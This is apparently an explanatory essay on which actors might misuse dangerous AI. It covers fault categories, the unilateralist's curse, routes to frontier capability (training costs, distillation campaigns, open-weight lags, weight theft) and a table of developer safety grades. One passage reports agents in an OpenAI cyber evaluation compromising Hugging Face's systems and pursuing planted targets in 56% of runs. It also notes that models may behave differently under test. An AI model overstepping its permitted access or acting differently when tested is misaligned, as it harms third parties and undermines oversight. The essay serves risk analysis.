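# Who would be least careful with dangerous AI: judging the candidate actors

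## Careless, reckless and malicious actors

Artificial intelligence companies sell access to their models or publish them outright. Some of these models can now do things that would cause serious damage if the wrong person directed them, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. Identifying the actors of most concern means estimating both how careful a person or organisation would be and whether they could get such a model at all. A reckless company that cannot get a powerful model can do little harm with one, and a company that has one may still be fairly safe if it takes good precautions.

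A dangerous capability is the ability of an AI system to contribute substantially to mass-casualty weapons, to large-scale cyberattacks or to escape from human control. Developers have turned parts of this into thresholds, levels of capability at which their own rules demand stronger protection. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

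- It can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about), at all levels of severity and in many well-protected real systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra meets the threshold, the first model it has rated at that level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level.

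Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a secondary summary, a model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them with potentially catastrophic results. The same summary says Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if it could stand in for the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this conclusion rests mostly on the model's poor strategic judgement and advice in tests run by people, which are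 slow and expensive to repeat.

Thresholds also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the older CB-2 wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the May 2026 wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists from end to end. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold. Both companies write their own thresholds and judge their own models against them.

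### Agents and open-weight models

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, without a person approving each step. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By the time of its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they could browse the web, run code and operate computers. A capable agent can do harm that no user asked for, so OpenAI plans Astra's safeguards around unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users.

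A model's weights are the numerical parameters set during training. A developer that keeps the weights private runs the model on servers it controls, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and alter it, including its training to refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open-weight models have lagged behind the strongest closed ones, so a capability that a handful of companies have today may later reach a much larger group.

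### Three kinds of fault

American criminal law has a ready vocabulary for how blameworthy an actor is. The *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, introduced in 1962, and its four states of mind now dominate American criminal law, as Antill (2022) notes. Under the Code a person acts:

- purposely, when the harm is his conscious object;
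- knowingly, when he is aware that the harm is practically certain to follow;
- recklessly, when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it;
- negligently, when he should be aware of such a risk and is not.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. They differ mainly in whether the actor saw the risk.

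A careless actor fails to notice a serious risk it should have noticed. A reckless actor knows of the risk and takes it without adequate justification, and a malicious actor intends the harm. The Code also has a "knowing" actor, such as a company that keeps selling model access to a client it is practically certain will attack someone. The Code ranks acting knowingly just below acting purposely. But the company does not want the attack, and a large enough fine would probably end the sale, so for choosing a remedy, it belongs with reckless actors.

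OpenAI itself may have been careless in running ExploitGym, one of its cyber evaluations. Agents in the evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented this, which implies that they were not in force during the evaluation. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards went after planted security targets in 56% of simulated runs. A similar test beforehand would presumably have exposed the danger, which is a reason to call the episode careless, although that judgment relies on hindsight. If somebody at the company had seen the risk and gone ahead anyway, that would have been reckless.

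Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of early 2018 is a clearer example of recklessness. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. A malicious actor, such as a fraudster who uses generated text and speech to run automated phishing attacks, intends the harm from the start.

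### What works on whom

A careless actor lacks a piece of information, and supplying it may be enough. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and strengthened its isolation, network controls and monitoring. The Uber engineers already knew that emergency brakes prevent collisions, so telling them would have changed nothing. Personal liability, or a boss who rewarded caution, might have. A detailed warning about what a model can do may encourage a malicious actor to use it. Penalties deter only those with something to lose. A fraudster may fear prison, but a person who hopes to die along with everyone else will not, and the only reliable remedy in that case is to keep the capability out of reach.

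The AI Safety Fundamentals team, in an introduction to AI governance, derives a similar list of remedies from the causes of harmful decisions. Awareness addresses misjudgement, and deterrence addresses externalities, where a developer keeps the gains of a hasty release but bears a small fraction of the global risk. Nonproliferation slows the spread of the capability, which reduces the number of actors who can make a harmful decision on their own, whatever their reasons.

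Remedies don't match kinds of fault exactly. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's drafters, who defended punishing negligence by arguing that the prospect of a sentence gives people an extra motive to take care before acting. Liability can therefore influence careless actors too, as long as they know it exists. Denying access works on everyone, but it also burdens honest users. OpenAI, for example, expects its checks on Astra to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work. This is a reason to find out whether an actor is careless, reckless or malicious before denying access.

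### Other ways of dividing the risks

AI policy more often divides risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that people who think in terms of misuse focus on a malicious person's motives and access, while those who think in terms of accidents focus on an engineer's patience, competence or caution. They add a third category, structure, which covers the competition and incentives that push even competent, well-meaning people towards risky choices. If the structure is bad enough, changing one agent's behaviour barely affects the level of risk. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

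Recklessness fits badly into the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. A commenter under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reads the post as saying that negligent but unintended catastrophes fall between the two categories and may make up most of the danger. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He is right about usage, but "accident" is of little help in ranking actors if it covers both an unforeseeable failure and a brake that somebody switched off. The structural view is harder to dismiss. If Uber's rivals faced the same pressures, ranking firms by character would miss much of the problem, and replacing the worst firm might achieve little.

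Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether the intent was held by states, institutions, individuals or an AI system. An intent to kill some people is enough for the deaths to count as intentional. In one of their stories, governments are at war with robotics companies. After an attack on one company, another releases pathogens and withholds a vaccine to protect its staff and to use in bargaining. Most of humanity dies, and Critch and Tsimerman count this as intentional by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. In their unintentional story, nobody wants anyone dead, but solar panels gradually become more profitable than farmland in an economy of machines. The scheme distinguishes several kinds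 of malicious actor but groups the careless with the reckless, so it is more useful for judging who might want a catastrophe than who might cause one through carelessness or recklessness.

### When is a known risk unjustified?

An actor who knowingly takes a risk is not reckless if the risk is justified. The Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation he knows is very likely to be fatal because he reasonably believes the patient has no safer option. They admitted that no formula determines which risks are justified, and left that judgement to the jury.

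*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) examines the ethics of the risks AI developers take. Häggström first imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. In the AI case, nobody has a reliable probability, the possible gains and losses are both vastly larger, and the people at risk are not asked, as the passengers were. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the duty of restraint.

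The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström declines to name a figure. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he does not rest his case on this, since multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a disputed method. He objects more firmly to applying the parameter to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of survival would fall below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

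His argument depends heavily on his estimate that the present risk is in double-digit percentages, which many people would contest. He answers that developers should have to show that the risk is small, and that testing before release cannot show this, partly because a capable model might behave differently under test. He is more cautious about consent. Giving every person a veto would block almost any large project, so he asks for democratic consent from the public as a whole, which no developer has obtained.

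The leading companies cannot plead ignorance of the danger. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 25%. They have to argue instead that their work is justified, and Häggström reports that they usually do so by saying that if they hold back, someone else will build it. This argument deserves to be taken seriously. If five firms are close to a dangerous system and the most careful of them withdraws, the system still arrives, perhaps a little later, from a firm with weaker precautions. The companies are defending themselves roughly as a surgeon would, by arguing that every other option is worse.

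Häggström replies that an explanation is not automatically an excuse, and that firms which reason this way behave like players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In his short history of the industry, OpenAI came partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Each founder who accepted the argument added a competitor, which made the argument more plausible to the next founder. The argument also holds only if rivals would get there about as soon and would be less careful. Even if both are true, it justifies staying in the race but does not excuse a firm for skipping precautions that its rivals take.

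### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous acts can also come from people with good motives and reasonable judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it does good overall. Each member estimates the step's value with random error. If the step is harmful, whether it is taken depends on the member who overestimates its value the most.

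Suppose five laboratories can each publish the weights of a similar model, and the true value of publishing is −1 on some scale, a net harm. Their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. The average, −0.94, is close to the truth, but the fifth laboratory publishes because its own estimate is positive. The other four laboratories' decisions not to publish don't prevent the harm.

This is no freak result. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor wrongly sees a benefit with probability $p$ = 0.159. The chance that at least one of $N$ independent actors does so is $1-(1-p)^N$:

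| Actors able to act | Chance that at least one acts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Real developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are not independent. As more actors join, the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step would therefore rise more slowly than it would with independent errors, but it would still rise, even if each newcomer were as careful as the rest.

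Bostrom and colleagues propose that each actor become more cautious as the group grows. One way is to estimate the value of a step as if everyone else had considered it and declined. In their example, which assumes that good and bad initiatives are equally common, two actors should each require an estimated value above 0.54 before acting. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. Actors can also defer to a vote or an existing institution. Microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they halted recombinant DNA research until a conference the following year could agree on guidelines.

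Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers, and that a rule of conformity might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, goes further, arguing that where caution matters, as with weapons technology, people already understand the harms and well-meaning individuals play at most a minor part. The 2016 paper by Bostrom and colleagues includes a case that weakens that last claim. In the late 1970s, when perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and all had kept it secret, the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The general defence of mavericks is sound where a society can notice and undo a mistake, but it is much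 weaker for the release of a dangerous model's weights, because one well-meaning laboratory can make that decision alone and nobody can reverse it.

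## Which actors can reach dangerous capability, and how

An actor's reach is the most capable AI it can obtain by any means. It can train a model, distil one from somebody else's, download open weights, rent access, or steal private weights. Training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so very few organisations can do it. Downloading open weights costs almost nothing, but the strongest open models arrive some months after the closed ones, so the reach of most actors depends a good deal on the length of that delay.

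### Training a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Training consists mostly of arithmetic on specialised chips, and researchers measure it by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates of this total for many models, though it labels those for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is more certain.

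A rough conversion into money assumes that one chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 4 million | $8 million | 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 46 million | $92 million | 21,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 350 million | $690 million | 160,000 |

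The same method gives $4.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported about $5.6 million, so the method may underestimate costs a little. It also covers only the final training run. Failed runs, experiments, data and salaries are extra, and can easily cost more than that run. As for staff, DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists around 200 authors.

The largest technology firms and a few very well-funded startups can train frontier models. Many more companies and most governments could train a model like Kimi K2.5, provided they can hire people who have done it before. Others have followed the leaders quickly in the past. According to AI Safety Fundamentals, Huawei researchers released a model of comparable size to GPT-3 about a year after OpenAI announced it, and within another half-year roughly six developers had one.

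Chips are the main obstacle besides money. American export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy, but some chips get through anyway. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A small group would struggle to buy or rent thousands of chips without anybody noticing.

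Decentralised training could remove the need for a single large data centre. Participants pool chips in different places and exchange updates over the internet. Ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre, so each site trains alone for many steps and then shares a compressed update. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way, with machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6×10²² FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 and a thousandth of that used for GPT-5.

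Larger runs have followed, and the method might eventually matter a great deal for governments that hope to control AI by watching big data centres. It helps a lone individual less, because INTELLECT-1's contributors supplied data-centre chips and somebody still had to recruit and coordinate them.

### Why falling costs widen access

The cost of any fixed level of AI capability falls over time, even though the best model available keeps getting more expensive. If some level is dangerous, an actor can wait until it can afford that level, without ever matching the best models.

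Better algorithms are one cause. Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given performance in language modelling halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, a training run that costs $92 million today would cost about $11.5 million in two years. It would cost about $28 million at the slow end of the interval and $3.3 million at the fast end. These figures don't include any fall in the price of chips.

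Gundlach and colleagues dispute how far these gains apply to small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments and a survey of other innovations explained less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest that they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, which is the design behind current language models, and its advantage grows with computation. If they are right, an actor with a small budget has gained much less from better algorithms than the headline rate suggests.

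The price of using a model has fallen faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by around 5 to 10 times a year, and attributes this to economic forces and better hardware as well as algorithms. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers at Epoch used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox web browser that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working one-click exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. If that price fell at the same rate as benchmark prices, each exploit would cost $100 to $200 a year later. That is an extrapolation, but it shows how a task that once required a company's budget can become affordable for a hobbyist. As that happens, more actors can do harm on their own, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

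### Distilling a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. An outsider can do it with a competitor's model by sending it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers.

An outsider who already has a decent model can improve it cheaply. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford and other institutions took a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had published and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about $14 at the rental price assumed above, not counting the much larger cost to Alibaba of building the original. Epoch AI lists the new model, s1-32B, at 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and Alibaba's original at 47%.

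Competing with the leading companies this way takes a research team, a strong base model and far more data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. At an assumed ten cents per exchange, MiniMax's exchanges would have cost $1.3 million, far less than a frontier training run. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

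OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives eleven days earlier. In its memo, which The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes, it said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and that associated accounts had disguised their source through third-party routers. The accusations have since multiplied:

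- In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest such campaign against it so far. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), relaying The Hacker News, later gave 151 million exchanges for one Alibaba operation.
- On 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports.
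- On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' claims as groundless and without legal basis. It called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

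Anthropic says it matched internet addresses and request metadata to particular laboratories, and in Moonshot's case to the public profiles of senior staff. That is fairly specific evidence, although Anthropic is both the accuser and a competitor, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. In its reply, the ministry seems to dispute mainly whether the practice is wrong. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the American developers are themselves accused of taking other people's data without permission.

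Anthropic says the progress of Chinese models depends "in significant part" on distillation, but the disclosures don't measure its effect. Distillation may produce narrower ability than training does. In a memo described in ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillers could release products that seem comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

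Developers try to block distillation by detecting repetitive patterns of questions, verifying customers and sharing evidence with one another. Distillers respond by buying access through resellers. Anthropic found that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with traffic from unrelated customers.

### Downloading open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, and one competent person can get it running, but the hardware costs money. Compressed to about half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 540 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has just enough memory to hold it, and renting one costs about $16 an hour at the price assumed earlier. Criminals, hobbyists and religious sects can all afford that.

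Once a model's weights are public, its developer loses control of it, and very little keeps other actors from using its dangerous capabilities. Government review may not help. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly no open ones so far. The only real obstacle is the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one.

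In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open model beat it in at least 5% of simulated rankings, which Epoch produced by resampling the benchmark scores. This test is generous to open models, and when Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months. The capability gap at any one time averaged 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

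The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before.

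AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack unaided. One network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this network as a closed model released nearly seven months before it, and V4-Pro did worse. The overall lag behind closed models is therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against applying the result to anything but cyber capability.

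Later evidence falls at the upper end of that range. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. When the frontier is moving quickly, a lag of this size can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

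Some people cannot get access to a server to run a model, and those who rent one leave a trail of payments to a hosting company. Epoch AI therefore also estimated how soon frontier performance reaches a home computer. Its latest estimate, from August 2025 and now more than a year old, considers models that fit on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Such a card can hold about 40 billion compressed parameters and still have room for working memory. Epoch fitted one trend line to the best of these models and another to the best models of any kind, then measured the average lag between them. It was 6.3 to 7.4 months on three measures and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Epoch summarises this as 6 to 12 months, but cautions that the practical lag may be longer because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular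 benchmarks.

### Renting access

A customer needs only an account, a payment method and an ordinary computer to rent a closed model. A run of up to 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Almost anyone can afford that, and renting gives access to the best models on sale as soon as they are released.

However, the customer works under the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can keep its most dangerous models for approved users. Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Resellers get around these sales restrictions fairly easily, but they help a distiller more than an attacker. A distiller's questions may each look harmless, and only the pattern across thousands of them reveals the distillation. Somebody who wants a working exploit has to ask for harmful help in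 some form, and buying the account from a reseller doesn't hide that request from a filter. An attacker might split the job into innocent-looking pieces or trick the model, but neither method is reliable.

Customers can also rent open-weight models from hosting companies, so they don't need their own hardware. The host then chooses which safeguards to apply. AISI used such hosts in its tests and found its work "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied when asked again a few times.

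### Stealing weights

A successful thief gets a frontier model with no lag and no supervision. The thief also needs servers to run it, but that is a minor expense, and the cost of the theft itself depends on how well the developer guards the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, define five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

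- Level 1 stops amateurs with a budget of up to about $1,000.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers making a modest effort, with up to about $10,000.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and malicious employees, with around ten people and up to $1 million.
- Level 4 stops routine operations by leading state hacking agencies, with around a hundred people and up to $10 million.
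- Level 5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with around a thousand people and up to $1 billion.

RAND expected the fifth level to take years of work and help from governments. So a determined major state could probably steal most models, while a criminal group would need to find a developer below level 3 or recruit an insider. Recruiting an insider may be easier. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked online in March 2023, within days of Meta sharing them with selected researchers. Few actors need to steal a model if a comparable open-weight one is due in six months. Theft is therefore most attractive to those who cannot wait or who want a capability that nobody plans to publish.

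### From a closed model to a home computer

The hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful example because AISI's tests cover its first two stages. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026. Even this starting date is slightly uncertain, because developers have a model for some time before releasing it and the comparable GPT-5.3-Codex came out the same day.

In the second stage, the capability reaches open-weight models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks in June 2026, four months after Opus 4.6 was released. On the simulated networks, which test sustained attacks, it matched only the older Opus 4.5. If sustained attacks are the relevant measure, open-weight models had not fully reached the capability by June, and with a seven-month lag they would reach it in September.

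The third stage, running on a single gaming card, is a forecast. Adding Epoch's 6 to 12 months to the original release gives a date between August 2026 and February 2027. The engineer Ahmad Osman, in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), expects a card with 32 gigabytes of memory to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in late 2027, and calls that estimate conservative.

The later date looks more plausible for hacking, because Epoch assumed that the model keeps about 8,000 tokens in working memory and a long attack needs more. By Epoch's figures, keeping 20,000 tokens leaves less room on the card for the model itself, so the largest model that fits shrinks from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

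Capabilities can move from a leading model to consumer hardware faster when the knowledge fits in a short answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Just over seven months later, in July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74%. That model, from the South Korean company LG, fits on one gaming graphics card. Answering science questions and breaking into a network are different enough that neither lag should be taken as a general rule.

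### Why the lag in danger may differ

Open models' lag on public benchmarks can understate how long the public has before a danger arrives. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. The post has little data, and some of the difference may come from hosting companies running the open models badly.

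Doing harm also takes more than a capable model. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to remove the intruder, and a biological weapon requires materials and laboratory work. Epoch AI reports no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents between its June and September 2026 polls with Ipsos. That is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but we could learn little from such polls about rare, very large attacks.

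There may also be less time than the lag suggests. An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for a particular target and doesn't refuse to help. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer open-weight model, is far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks but helped British and American government testers with exploits without refusing. A weaker model like that may be the most dangerous one available to a criminal whom the closed models refuse.

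Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full network run with V4-Pro costs $1.19. One run with Opus costs $85, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the same money. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, but a motivated attacker might. The measured lags probably understate how long an open model takes to match a closed one in every respect, and overstate how long it takes to become useful to somebody dangerous.

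The table below applies the five routes to the seven kinds of actor. The entries are rough judgements about a typical member of each group, and a rich or unusually skilled member could do more.

| Kind of actor | Train a frontier model | Distil | Download open weights | Rent access | Steal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startups short of money or computing power | No, though some can train smaller models | Yes, if they evade detection | Yes | Yes | Unlikely, with a business to lose |
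| Founders who reject safety constraints | Only with very large backing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Large technology firms whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Able to try, but little need |
| Hobbyists who remove safeguards | No | On a small scale | Yes, limited by hardware | Yes, under supervision | No |
| People who release autonomous agents on purpose | No | On a small scale | Yes | Yes, until the developer closes the account | No |
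| Criminal groups | No | Possible, but little need | Yes | Yes, including through stolen accounts | The best groups, from a developer below level 3 |
| Apocalyptic and omnicidal movements | No | Unlikely | Yes | Yes, under supervision | Unlikely without an insider |

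## Rating how careful AI developers are

Several organisations rate how responsibly the leading AI companies behave. The broadest of these ratings is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. The index's grades are useful evidence of how careful companies are, but they mix what companies do with what companies publish.

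### How the Institute grades companies

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company ran on its flagship model for dangerous capabilities, and any outside checks on them.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the company's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to protections.
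- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human ability.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying.

The Institute's staff collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent every company a survey of 35 questions. They passed the evidence to a panel of seven academics and advocates, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The reviewers gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, against absolute standards, and decided how much each indicator should count. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. A company's overall score is the unweighted average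 of its six domain scores.

The table gives the results, with the previous overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
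| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | not rated | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

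Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's (0.55 points against 0.52), though the Institute's summary gives it less emphasis. Some of the movement may come from changes in the grading. Between editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the Institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

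The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain and a typical grade lies 0.7 from the panel's average, which is about two steps on the scale. If their errors are independent, the difference between two companies' overall scores has a standard error of about 0.18. On these assumptions, we can learn nothing from the order of Z.ai and Alibaba and little from the order of DeepSeek and Mistral, but the gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta is much too large to be noise.

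### How xAI got its grade

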